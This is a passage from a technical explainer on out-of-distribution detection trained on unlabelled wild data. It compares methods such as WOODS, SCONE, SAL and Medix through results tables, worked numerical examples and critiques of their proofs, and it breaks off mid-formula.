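| Free energy | no | 72.12 | 79.69 | 75.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance | no | 59.63 | 82.03 | 75.96 |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 18.89 | 95.09 | 71.65 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 19.72 | 95.19 | 73.46 |
| WOODS | yes | 11.53 | 97.45 | 74.79 |
| WOODS-alt | yes | 7.80 | 97.43 | 75.22 |

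The Mahalanobis method scores an image by its distance from the known classes in feature space. Energy fine-tuning, from Liu and colleagues' 2020 work on free energy, trains the network to give outliers high energy.

These results date from 2022, and newer methods have improved on them. Having wild data mattered more than the choice of method, since even Outlier Exposure, with nine tenths of its outliers mislabelled, cut FPR95 to less than a third of the best figure without wild data. WOODS lost less classification accuracy than Outlier Exposure, and most of its advantage in FPR95 came from the two hardest collections. On photographs of places, its FPR95 was 37.90%, against 60.24% for Outlier Exposure, and on textures it was 17.92% against 27.89%. On house numbers, both methods were below 2%.

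Katz-Samuels and colleagues then varied π, always taking the novel part of the wild data from 300,000 random web images. The table gives FPR95 in percent. "Same" means the test images were also random web images, and "other" is the average over the five collections from the main experiment.

| π | Outlier Exposure, same | Energy, same | WOODS, same | Outlier Exposure, other | Energy, other | WOODS, other |
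|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 64.9 | 59.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.2 | 64.2 | 55.5 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.2 | 65.4 | 56.1 | 49.9 | 64.7 | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| 0.5 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 47.9 |
| 1.0 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 46.6 |

Every method gets worse as novel images become rarer, including the one whose objective does not contain π. At π = 0.05, a batch of 128 wild images holds only about six novel ones. WOODS has its largest lead over Outlier Exposure at π = 0.1. At π = 0.5, Outlier Exposure is slightly ahead on house numbers and textures. WOODS loses its lead at π = 1.0, where the wild sample is entirely novel, as Outlier Exposure assumes. Outlier Exposure is then far ahead on house numbers (46.5% for Outlier Exposure, 62.1% for WOODS).

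The two experiments also gave very different results at the same share of novel inputs. With π = 0.1, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.5% when the novel training images came from the same collection as the novel test images, and 54.3% on the same five collections when the novel training images were random web images. Matching the training and test novelties was not enough, since FPR95 was still 55.5% when both were random web images. The low error seems to require test novelties that vary little and are of the same kind as those in the wild sample, as on a road where the only animals are deer.

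### Tuning without clean novel data

Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose the settings for WOODS, including the step size for λ and the factor for β, using validation data that included clean novel images. In the main experiment, these images came from the same collection as the test images. The rival methods were tuned with similar data, so the comparison may be fair. But a deployer has no such images, so the published error rates may be lower than a deployer could achieve.

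Their appendix describes a way to tune on wild data instead. Engineers set each candidate model's threshold so that 95% of held-back ID images pass, then keep the model that accepts the fewest held-back wild images. This choice is correct for the same reason as before, and again doesn't require knowing π. But the factor 1/π again magnifies sampling error. If two models accept 20% and 30% of novel images, their wild acceptance rates differ by 1 percentage point at π = 0.1 and by 0.2 points at π = 0.02. With 10,000 wild images, the standard error of each rate at π = 0.02 is about 0.25 points. Comparing the models on the same images cancels some of that noise, though the thresholds add more. The appendix proves a guarantee for this procedure, but the published results do not use the procedure.

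### Tests by other researchers

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran the published WOODS code on harder data, where the ID and novel classes came from the same kind of image collection. In one test, six CIFAR-10 classes were ID and the other four were novel. Averaged over four such benchmarks, FPR95 at π = 0.1 was 37.9% for WOODS and 36.7% for Outlier Exposure. At π = 0.9 it was 25.6% for WOODS, 20.1% for Outlier Exposure and 16.3% for energy fine-tuning. So WOODS's lead on the standard benchmarks doesn't extend to novel inputs that look more like the known classes. Methods that filter the wild sample before training, such as those in *LoD* and *Medix* (2025), now use WOODS as a baseline.

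An evaluation on apple leaves was closer to a real application. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a network on 8,527 photographs of leaves that were healthy or had one of four diseases. The wild sample combined 1,505 more leaf photographs with 1,600 images of unrelated objects, so π was about 0.5. The novel test images showed cars, textures and flowers, and none came from the collections used in training. The table gives FPR95 for each of these three categories, in percent.

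| Method | Extra training data | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | none | 93.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | none | 94.2 | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| Outlier Exposure | clean novel images | 93.6 | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning | clean novel images | 92.3 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| WOODS | unlabelled mixture | 91.6 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 |

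WOODS improved on plain confidence but still accepted more than four in five cars and flowers. Giving each class its own yes-or-no output, which needs no wild data, did nearly as well on cars and textures and better on flowers. Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning both received the 1,600 novel images without any leaves mixed in, so the comparison with them shows the value of clean novel data rather than how those methods cope with contamination. When Shah used the same clean images to train an extra class for novelties, FPR95 fell to 0.1% or less on all three test sets.

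The training loop was also unstable. With α = 0.05 and a step size of 0.1 for λ, the β for the limit on ID rejections grew past 20, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of ID images rose from about −8 towards zero. Shah stabilised the training by cutting the step size to 0.001, raising α to 0.1 and capping β at 5. Shah says the growing β made the wild-data loss dominate. But in the original formulas, a larger β strengthens the penalty for rejecting ID images, which should push their energies down, so a difference in implementation may have contributed. Shah had limited computing power and tried only a few settings for each method, so better tuning might improve the results.

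Shah expects WOODS to do better in practice because deployed systems would collect an even higher proportion of novel inputs than this test used. Katz-Samuels and colleagues instead expect most inputs to remain familiar, and their sweep suggests that WOODS would then do worse.

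## How covariate-shifted data misleads the detector, and the energy margin

WOODS can ignore the novel share because, once the detector reaches its limit on rejected ID images, only novel images can still change the wild acceptance rate. This no longer holds when the wild sample contains snowy cars, because they can change the rate too, and the detector lowers its training loss by rejecting them along with the deer.

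As before, the detector rejects a share r of ID images and accepts a share v of novel ones. Let a be the share of shifted images that it accepts. Then

share of wild images accepted = (1 − π_c − π_s)(1 − r) + π_c a + π_s v

With r at its limit α, training minimises π_c a + π_s v. Engineers want v to be low and a to be high, but lowering either one reduces this sum. With π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1, rejecting one more percentage point of the shifted images reduces it as much as rejecting five more percentage points of the novel ones.

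The table compares two made-up detectors that both reject 5% of ID images, with π_s = 0.1.

| Detector | Shifted accepted | Novel accepted | Wild accepted, π_c = 0.5 | Wild accepted, π_c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 5% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| E | 70% | 90% | 82.0% | 92.0% |

Detector E lets nine in ten deer through, but it has the lower wild acceptance rate when half of the wild data is shifted. Here the order of detectors with the same r depends on the ratio of π_c to π_s, which the engineers don't know, whereas in the two-part mixture the order was the same for any novel share. Tuning on held-back wild data would also pick E at π_c = 0.5.

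A flexible network can reject both snowy cars and deer, because both differ from sunny traffic, and so bring the sum close to zero. The more likely failure is therefore a detector that correctly rejects deer but also treats snowy cars as a new class.

### From rejection to misclassification

In WOODS, the detector and the classifier use the same class scores, so training the detector to reject a snowy car can also stop the classifier from naming it correctly. Marking an image OUT means raising its free energy above zero, which requires low scores for every class. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that training to raise the energy lowers each score in proportion to the probability of its class. For scores of 4, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%, so training pushes the top score down 2.7 times as hard as the next one.

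The gap between the scores shrinks as a result. This alone would not change the predicted class, because the pushes become equal as the scores meet. But all images share one network, so when the gap is small, an adjustment made for another image can change the prediction.

Bai and colleagues first saw the effect on handwritten digits. They trained WOODS on wild data that was 30% corrupted digits and 40% pictures of clothing. The trained model classified 97.88% of clean digits correctly but only 88.10% of corrupted ones.

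The next experiment used a CIFAR-10 mixture of clean photographs, noisy photographs and house numbers. An ordinary classifier gets 75.05% of the noisy photographs right. WOODS got 76.44% of them right with no noisy images in the wild sample, 73.65% at π_c = 0.1, 65.55% at 0.2, 52.76% at 0.5 and 52.84% at 0.9. Its accuracy on clean photographs stayed near 95% and its FPR95 never exceeded 2.2%, so the drop was not visible in either measure.

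According to the formula, a larger π_c increases the reward for rejecting noisy images. This explains the decline better than Bai and colleagues' suggestion that a larger π_c means a more severe shift, because each image is just as noisy at every π_c. The decline may stop at 0.5 because by then the detector already rejects nearly all the noisy images.

### Outlier Exposure has the same side effect

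Methods that treat the whole wild sample as novel did even worse. At π_c = 0.5, where half of the wild sample was noisy photographs of known classes, accuracy on those photographs was 37.61% for Outlier Exposure and 20.74% for energy fine-tuning.

Training on clean outliers can also reduce accuracy. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure, using a separate collection of novel images as outliers. For shifted test images, they used corrupted CIFAR-10 images and two other collections with the same classes. Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most kinds of novel image, though not of handwritten digits. However, it cut accuracy on the shifted images by over 10% and also lowered ID accuracy. Li and colleagues argue that a network trained to be uncertain about a large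 and varied set of images will also be uncertain about unfamiliar versions of known classes.

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues gives this argument a mathematical form:

average loss on shifted images ≥ C − (average of √(2u) over novel images) − 2d

Here u measures how far the predicted class probabilities for a novel image are from uniform, and Outlier Exposure drives it towards zero. The term d measures how differently the available networks can behave on shifted and novel images, and C does not depend on which of those networks training selects. If d is small, making the network uncertain about the deer also makes it uncertain about the snowy cars, but the bound is uninformative if d is large.

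The theorem bounds the loss rather than the number of mistakes. With ten classes and one correct label per image, the constants in the proof keep the bound at or below 0.8. A network that gives the right class a probability of 45% has about that loss but can still classify every image correctly. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not predict a ten-point drop in accuracy.

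Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the outlier penalty in energy fine-tuning. A weight of 0.0001 cut FPR95 from 20.57% to 14.69% and left the error on noisy CIFAR-10 images nearly unchanged at 9.46%. The usual weight of 0.1 cut FPR95 further, to 6.11%, but raised that error to 24.38%.

Their own method avoids most of the conflict by recording novelty in a separate quantity. The network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. Training spreads this distribution out for novel images while keeping the resulting class probabilities near their earlier values. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on noisy images was 88.01%, compared with 87.35% for an ordinary classifier, and FPR95 fell from 41.96% to 5.89%. But the method needs a clean set of novel images for training.

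### The energy margin

Bai and colleagues kept the wild sample and tightened the limit on ID images instead, in a method called SCONE ("Semantic and Covariate Out-of-distribution LearNing via Energy Margins"). WOODS limits the share of ID images with an energy above zero, while SCONE limits the share with an energy at or above a negative margin η. The boundary between IN and OUT remains at zero, and setting η = 0 gives WOODS again.

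In the training loop, only the loss on ID images changes:

loss on an ID image = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(E(x) − η)))

With w = 1 and η = −10, an ID image with an energy of −4 has a loss of nearly 1, compared with 0.02 under WOODS. The loss drops to 0.05 only when the energy falls to about −13. In the experiments, typical ID energies fell from about −5 without a margin to about −16 with one.

The method relies on snowy cars being similar to sunny ones. If the network gives similar outputs for similar images, forcing the energy of sunny cars far below zero also lowers the energy of snowy cars. Lower energy means a higher score for at least one class, which should be "car" because the network also has to classify the sunny cars correctly. The energy of deer that look unlike any vehicle can stay above zero.

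Even with the margin, rejecting shifted images still improves the training objective, because each rejected snowy car lowers the wild acceptance rate. A network that could change its output abruptly between similar images would satisfy the margin on sunny cars and reject all the snowy ones. SCONE depends on the network being too smooth to do this.

The shape of the wild loss may also help. With w = 1, it pushes an image's energy up about 30,000 times more weakly at −12 than at −1. The loss therefore barely affects a snowy car once its energy is very low, or a deer that has reached a very low energy by mistake.

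### A proof for two classes

Bai and colleagues prove that a large enough margin protects shifted images in a simplified setting with two classes, where the network represents each image as a list of features that training does not alter. Every shifted image lies within a distance δ of some ID image of the same class. The classifier learns a single number D(x) and uses D/2 and −D/2 as the scores for classes 1 and 2, so it predicts class 1 when D is positive and class 2 when D is negative. D changes by at most L for each unit of distance between features. The proof also assumes that the classifier labels every ID image correctly and that each has an energy below η.

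The proof has three steps.

1. The energy is E = −log(e^{D/2} + e^{−D/2}). The sum inside the logarithm is at most 2e^{|D|/2}, so an energy below η implies |D| > −2η − 2 log 2. A lower margin therefore moves each ID image further from the boundary between the classes.
2. Moving from an ID image to a nearby shifted image changes D by at most Lδ. If η < −log 2 − Lδ/2, this change is too small to reverse the sign of D, so the shifted image gets the right class.
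3. The energy of the shifted image is at most −|D|/2. This is negative, so the detector marks the image IN.

Suppose L = 2 and δ = 3. The condition requires η to be below about −3.7. With η = −5, every ID image has |D| above 8.6. The change is at most 6, which leaves |D| above 2.6 for every shifted image and its energy below −1.3. (The last bound in the printed proof omits a term Lδ/2, but the conclusion still holds.)

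The result about acceptance is uninformative in this setting, because a detector with its boundary at zero accepts every possible input, including every deer. The two scores are opposites, so e^{D/2} + e^{−D/2} is at least 2 and the energy is at most −log 2, or about −0.69.

The classification result is substantive, but it depends on the same restriction. In an ordinary network, the two scores can rise together, so low energy does not guarantee a safe distance from the class boundary. For example, scores of 20 and 19.9 give an energy of about −20.6, which satisfies a margin of −20, but the scores differ by only 0.1.

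L is also a property of the trained network that the engineers don't set. A network can meet a margin five times as deep by making all its scores about five times as large, which makes L five times as large too. Lδ/2 then grows along with the margin, so the condition may be no closer to holding. Penalties on large weights discourage this scaling, but the proof doesn't quantify their effect.

The experiments also relax the requirement that every ID image satisfy the limits. They use α = 0.05, so some ID images can lie above the margin. The proof does not cover shifted images whose only close neighbours are among those ID images.

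The proof uses only the limits on ID images and the distance δ, not the wild sample or the mixing weights. Its only assumption specific to known classes is that a nearby ID image has the same label. With the same smoothness, a motorcyclist within δ of a cyclist would get the label "cyclist" just as confidently as a cyclist in snow.

### Gains and costs in the experiments

The table repeats the WOODS results on CIFAR-10 and adds the SCONE results, all in percent. The novel images are house numbers, and π_s is 0.1 throughout.

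| π_c | Accuracy on shifted, WOODS | Accuracy on shifted, SCONE | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.44 | 76.52 | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 73.65 | 78.27 | 1.47 | 10.61 |
| 0.2 | 65.55 | 80.70 | 2.19 | 9.97 |
| 0.5 | 52.76 | 84.69 | 2.11 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 52.84 | 86.18 | 1.80 | 13.68 |

Covariate-shifted data in the wild sample harms WOODS but helps SCONE, which adds an energy margin. At π_c = 0.5, the margin raises accuracy on noisy images by almost 32 points, but it also raises FPR95 from 2.11% to 10.86%. ID accuracy hardly changes.

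Whether this is a good exchange depends on the mixture weights in deployment. With each detector at its 95% threshold and the default weights, SCONE classifies about 160 more shifted images correctly than WOODS per 1,000 inputs and accepts about 9 more novel ones. If the same two networks were deployed where only 1% of inputs are shifted and 10% are novel, SCONE would classify about 3 more images correctly and still accept about 9 more novel ones. Bai and colleagues did not vary π_s, so their results don't show how the exchange changes when novel images become rarer in training.

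SCONE trains with a boundary at zero, but FPR95 is measured at the 95% threshold. If about 5% of ID images lie above the margin, as the limit allows, that threshold is close to −10. An image with an energy of −5 is then IN at the trained boundary but OUT at the 95% threshold. The boundary at zero may therefore accept more novel images than the table suggests, while the 95% threshold would reject shifted images with energies between −10 and 0. Accuracy on shifted images covers all of them, including those the detector rejects.

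A larger test used 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, noisy versions of the same photographs as the shifted data, and plants as the novel data. Accuracy on shifted images rose from 44.46% to 65.34%, but FPR95 also rose, from 10.50% to 27.13%, so the detector accepted more than a quarter of the plant images as familiar.

The results also depend on the kind of novel data in the mixture. The next table gives them for CIFAR-10 at π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1. Its last column shows the lowest FPR95 among six detectors that use no wild data.

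| Novel images | Accuracy on shifted, WOODS | Accuracy on shifted, SCONE | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE | Best FPR95 without wild data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 52.76 | 84.69 | 2.11 | 10.86 | 12.89 |
| Cropped LSUN | 76.90 | 84.58 | 1.80 | 10.23 | 5.90 |
| Places | 54.58 | 85.21 | 30.48 | 37.56 | 40.14 |
| Textures | 83.14 | 85.56 | 39.10 | 37.15 | 15.00 |
| Resized LSUN | 78.75 | 80.31 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 26.62 |

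(For places, the last column leaves out one detector's 21.95%. The paper prints exactly the same FPR95 and AUROC for that detector on house numbers, which looks like a copying error.)

The noise and the weights are the same in every row, but the accuracy of WOODS ranges from 53% to 83%. The weights determine how much training gains by rejecting shifted images, but not how the network rejects them or what happens to the class scores. SCONE's accuracy is much steadier, but methods that don't use wild data beat it at detection on cropped LSUN and textures. *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) reports an FPR95 that is 8.34% lower than SCONE's on average on the same kind of mixture.

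Bai and colleagues also compared SCONE with methods designed to cope with changes of style. The best of these reached 79.17% on the noisy photographs, but unlike SCONE, these methods had not seen unlabelled images with the same kind of noise. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, SCONE averaged 86.4%, against 85.7% for ordinary training and 86.3% for the best rival. On sketches it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

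SCONE did less well in a test without shifted data in training. Zhang and colleagues used novel ImageNet photographs as outliers and a margin of 1, and measured accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images of 78.80% for SCONE, 80.14% for WOODS and 87.35% for an ordinary classifier. This is weak evidence about SCONE under its intended conditions, because a margin that small has almost no effect even when shifted data is present, but it does show that adding a margin is not enough by itself to protect accuracy. Naiknaware and colleagues found that SCONE's performance also degrades when the domain changes over time.

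### Which shifted images should pass

Bai and colleagues tested 19 kinds of corruption, and the margin improved accuracy most where WOODS was least accurate. On images blurred as if by frosted glass, accuracy rose from 38.22% to 69.32%. Artificial snow did much less harm to begin with, and accuracy rose only from 88.10% to 90.85%, while FPR95 rose from 2.42% to 13.22%. Engineers who worry mainly about snow would be accepting a much higher FPR95 for an accuracy gain of under three points.

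Even with the margin, the classifier gets three in ten of the frosted-glass images wrong, and a system that accepts them all acts on those errors. The goal of marking every shifted image IN suits mild shifts better than severe ones. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a detector should reject images with such artefacts even though the class is known. For the road system, a car seen through a slush-covered windscreen might be such a case.

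### Choosing the margin from unlabelled data

Engineers need to choose η without clean samples of snowy cars or deer. Bai and colleagues train one network for each of eight margins, run each detector on held-back wild images and record the share it marks OUT. They then choose the margin at which this share suddenly drops. The table gives results for π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1, leaving out two of the smaller margins.

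| Margin η | Share marked OUT | Accuracy on shifted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.49% | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| −1 | 57.53% | 55.55% | 2.56% |
| −2 | 55.54% | 58.47% | 3.19% |
| −10 | 17.30% | 84.69% | 10.86% |
| −20 | 16.23% | 84.57% | 19.04% |
| −50 | 16.20% | 84.56% | 19.24% |

The share falls from 55.54% to 17.30% between −2 and −10, so the procedure selects −10. This is a good choice here, because a larger margin does not improve accuracy and nearly doubles FPR95.

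The procedure doesn't take the mixing weights as an input, but in effect it estimates them, because it finds the point where the detector stops marking covariate-shifted inputs OUT while still marking novel ones. Before the drop, the share marked OUT is close to π_c + π_s, which is 60%. After the drop, it is closer to π_s, which is 10%. Engineers who treated the two observed shares as exact would estimate π_s at about 17% and π_c at about 41%.

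The estimate after the drop is too high. Novel images account for at most 10 of the 17.3 points, so at least 7.3 come from familiar or shifted images. More than two in five alarms are therefore false, even with the chosen margin.

Since unlabelled data alone cannot determine this split, the procedure must be relying on the assumption that shifted images lie closer to ID images than novel ones do. In the four-group example, suppose again that group 3 lies close to the training images and group 4 far from them. A small margin leaves both groups marked OUT, which is 40% of the wild data, and a larger margin accepts group 3 and lowers the share to 15%. The larger margin is right if group 3 contains snowy cars, but the engineers would see the same drop if it contained motorcyclists, and the detector would then wrongly accept a quarter of the wild data.

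The drop may also be too small to see. When all the shifted images move from OUT to IN, the share falls by at most π_c. At π_c = 0.02 that is two percentage points, less than the three-point drift in the table between η = 0 and η = −2. If there are no shifted images, a drop can come only from ID images that the detector had wrongly rejected or from novel images that it now wrongly accepts.

The effect of the margin also depends on how strong the shift is. Very mild shifts may produce no drop because the detector already accepts the images with no margin. If drizzle, rain and heavy snow all occur, images may cross the boundary a few at a time as the margin grows. If the shift is so strong that snowy cars are as unfamiliar as deer, both may cross the boundary together.

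Even the sharp drop in the table may be partly due to the choice of margins. ID energies were already around −5 without a margin, so most ID images satisfied a margin of −2, and training with it put little pressure on their energies. Most did not satisfy the next margin tried, −10. A finer grid between −2 and −10 might show a gradual decline.

The drop reflects how many images the detector rejects, not how many the classifier gets wrong. On out-of-focus images, SCONE raised accuracy only from WOODS's 94.76% to 94.86%, while FPR95 rose from 0.88% to 11.19%. WOODS may have classified the blurred images correctly but rejected them, in which case the share marked OUT fell because a larger margin let them in. Accepting them would be a benefit, but Bai and colleagues don't report how many shifted images each detector accepts.

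Engineers could check a drop by labelling a few dozen of the images that switch from OUT to IN at the chosen margin. The margin is working as intended if most of them show vehicles, but the engineers should go back to a smaller one if most show animals.

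## Sorting the wild sample with filters, graphs and human labels

WOODS and SCONE train on the whole wild sample. Other methods sort the sample first and train only on the inputs they select. They sort with a filter, a graph that links similar images, or human labels for a small part of the sample.

### SAL, a filter based on gradients

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a filter called SAL ("Separate And Learn") that uses gradients. The gradient for an image and a label lists how much the classifier's loss would change with each of the network's parameters. A truck in sunshine that the classifier already recognises has a small gradient for the label "truck". None of the classifier's labels is correct for a deer, so SAL uses whichever label the classifier predicts. The gradient then tends to be larger, because the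 network would have to change more to predict that label with confidence.

The method has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID images and average their gradients.
2. Compute the gradient of each wild image for its predicted label, and subtract the ID average.
3. Find the direction v in which these differences are largest, meaning the unit vector with the highest total of squared projections over the wild sample. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of differences.
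4. Score each wild image by its own squared projection on v.
5. Keep the wild images that score above a threshold T, set so that about 95% of ID images score below it. These are the candidate novel images.
6. Train a detector to separate the labelled ID images from the candidates, and go on training the classifier alongside it.

Suppose each gradient has only two entries. After step 2, three sunny scenes have differences of (0.2, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.1), and a deer has (3, 4). The direction v is almost exactly (0.6, 0.8), because the deer dominates the total. The deer scores (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4)² = 25, and no sunny scene scores above 0.02.

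The choice of direction matters. When Du and colleagues replaced the projection with a score based on the gradient's length, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.88% to 23.84%. It rose to 57.39% when they gave the wild images random labels instead of predicted ones. Step 6 also matters, since using the score from step 4 directly as a detector gave an FPR95 of 33.58%.

### Where the novel share enters SAL

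The direction v depends on π, although π appears in none of the six steps. Suppose ID gradients vary in one direction with a mean square of 1, and deer gradients lie in a perpendicular direction with a mean square of 9. The sum of squares is then proportional to 1 − π in the first direction and 9π in the second, so the filter picks the deer direction only if π is above 0.1. Below that, it picks the first direction, in which sunny scenes differ from one another, and the score carries no information about deer.

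The novel share also appears in the guarantees. With n labelled images, m wild images and d parameters, Du and colleagues bound the share of novel images that the filter misses by

δ + O( √( d / (π²n) ) ) + a similar term for the wild sample

The second term contains the same factor 1/π as the guarantee for WOODS, so rare novelties again require far more data. The first term, δ, is zero if the average wild gradient differs enough from the average ID gradient. When the best possible ID loss is zero, the difference has to be at least about 1.011√π. Du and colleagues measured a difference of 2.49 at π = 0.5, where the requirement is 0.71. But if the novel images stay the same and only become rarer, the difference shrinks in proportion to π and the requirement only in proportion to √π, so the condition fails once novel images are rare enough. The bound is also of little use for the networks in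 the experiments, which have far more parameters than there are labelled images (25,000), so √(d/n) is already above 1 before the division by π.

The final detector's guarantee contains the factor (1 − π)/π, which reflects how many ID images are among the candidates. The table shows the filter's measured errors with CIFAR-100 as ID data and textures as novel data. The fourth column can be calculated from the second and third.

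| π | ID images wrongly kept | Novel images missed | Share of candidates that are ID | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 37% | 48% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 30% | 32% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 22% | 19% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 20% | 6% | 5.64% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 26% | 1% | 5.88% |

At π = 0.05, nearly half of the candidates are familiar images, yet FPR95 hardly changes. The detector can tolerate this because its loss averages the labelled ID images and the candidates separately. The first average pushes a typical sunny scene towards IN, and the second pushes it about half as hard towards OUT, while a deer is pushed only towards OUT. This protection weakens as π falls further. At π = 0.005, with the first row's error rates, about 91% of the candidates would be familiar.

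### Results for SAL

On CIFAR-100 with π = 0.1, Du and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 1.88% for SAL and 7.80% for WOODS-alt, a variant of WOODS. SAL classified slightly fewer ID images correctly, 73.71% against 75.22%. Nearly all of SAL's lead in FPR95 came from photographs of places, where its FPR95 was 3.53% against 29.58%. On house numbers and both LSUN collections, both methods were at or below 0.12%.

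An appendix repeats the comparison at other novel shares. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the same five collections.

| π | Outlier Exposure | WOODS | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.6 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 18.2 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

SAL is best at every share, and its results vary less than those of the other two. In all these tests, the novel test images came from the same collection as the novel wild images, which makes the task much easier.

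SAL's lead over WOODS shrinks when the novel data in the wild sample differ from the novel data in the test set. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and random web images as the novel part of the wild sample, the average FPR95 on the five other collections was 7.5% for SAL and 9.6% for WOODS, and WOODS had the higher AUROC on three of the five. SAL kept a larger lead when the novel images resembled the known classes. With half of the CIFAR-100 classes as ID data and the other half as novel data, its FPR95 was 29.71%, against 41.28% for WOODS.

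### Medix, a filter based on medians

*Medix* keeps SAL's final training step but uses medians to choose the candidates. It takes the median of each gradient entry over all wild images and compares these medians with the ID average. For every wild image, it then calculates how much removing that image would narrow the gap between the two. The k images whose removal narrows this gap most become candidates, and the procedure repeats until further removals make little difference.

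The median is a natural choice because a minority of extreme values barely moves it. If one gradient entry is 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for three sunny scenes and 5 and 6 for two deer, the mean is 2.26 but the median is 0.2. But removing the deer at 6 changes the median as much as removing the deer at 5. A single entry shows only which side of the median an image lies on, so the filter has to combine many entries to detect a deer.

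Setting the batch size k involves an assumption about the number of novel images. In the experiments, k was 4,000, 7,000, 10,000 or 20,000, whichever gave the best detection. Choosing k this way requires images already known to be novel. The familiar part of the wild sample consisted of 25,000 CIFAR images. If 2% of such a sample were novel, it would contain about 500 novel images, and even the smallest batch would include almost 3,500 familiar ones.

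The theory in *Medix* goes further and assumes a filter that keeps exactly as many images as there are ID images in the sample, which amounts to knowing π. Apart from terms that shrink with more data or with better separation, the bounds are

- share of ID images discarded ≤ π / (1 − π)
- share of novel images missed ≤ (1 − π) / (2π), for π up to 0.5

The first bound holds for any filter that keeps this many images, even one that picks them at random, because such a filter cannot discard more ID images than there are novel ones. The bound reaches 100% at π = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments. The second bound is above 100% for any π below one third. The practical version, which removes images in batches, has no guarantee.

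On CIFAR-100 at π = 0.5, Medix had an average FPR95 of 5.42%, against 6.74% for WOODS. That comparison leaves out SAL, which averaged 1.4% at the same π. The Medix and SAL papers report identical figures for WOODS and Outlier Exposure at this π, so their set-ups seem to match. Medix also did better than WOODS when the wild sample contained random web images and the test used house numbers, with an FPR95 of 41.29% against 69.41%. WOODS did better with ImageNet as ID data and textures as novel data, at 5.43% against 7.53% for Medix.

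The detector's performance depends heavily on the quality of the filter. In one experiment, training the same detector on candidates chosen by low classifier confidence gave an FPR95 of 35.43% on CIFAR-100 and house numbers, compared with 0.16% for Medix. However, Medix's median filter is slow, taking 75 to 91 minutes to sort about 15,000 images on a data-centre GPU.

### The same idea for language-model outputs

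The two-part picture also applies to text. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) presents SAL alongside HaloScope, which looks for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in the unlabelled outputs of large language models. Much as SAL does, HaloScope first estimates which component each output belongs to and then trains a classifier, in this case for truthfulness. It makes the estimate using a subspace of the model's internal representations.

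Truthful outputs correspond to ID images, hallucinations to novel ones, and π is the share of outputs that are hallucinated. That share depends on what people ask, so it can differ between the sample and later use. The two components may overlap more than sunny roads and deer do, since a wrong date can read exactly like a correct one. A true answer about an obscure subject would pose the same difficulty as a snowy car, because it is unusual but belongs with the truthful outputs.

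### Shifted images among the candidates

The filters were built for mixtures of familiar and novel inputs, and their main experiments include no covariate-shifted wild data. An image of a car in snow also tends to have an unusual gradient, so SAL could select it as a candidate outlier and train the detector to reject it.

In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) tested the score directly on a wild sample of 40% clean CIFAR-10 photographs, 50% noisy ones and 10% textures, and counted the images it selected.

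| 100 wild images | ID | Shifted | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in a random sample | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Highest scores | 0 | 57 | 43 |
| Scores nearest to the 95% ID threshold | 44 | 50 | 6 |

The score separates familiar images from the rest very well, since none of them are in the top 100. It also generally ranks novel images above shifted ones, as novel images are over four times as common in the top 100 as in the sample. But the sample contains five times as many shifted images as novel ones, so most of the top 100 still show known classes. A detector trained on the top 100 as novel examples would learn mainly to reject noisy photographs.

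The outcome depends on the mixing weights. If shifted and novel images were equally common and their scores stayed the same, about 79% of the shifted and novel images at the top of the ranking would be novel. But their scores would probably change, because the direction v follows whichever kind of unusual image contributes most to the total.

### Linking similar images in a graph

Wang and Li try to place shifted images with their classes instead of removing them. Their method treats every altered copy of an image as a point in a graph, where the alterations include blurring, cropping and changing the colours. The link between two copies x and x′ has the strength

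w(x, x′) = η_u w_u(x, x′) + η_l w_l(x, x′)

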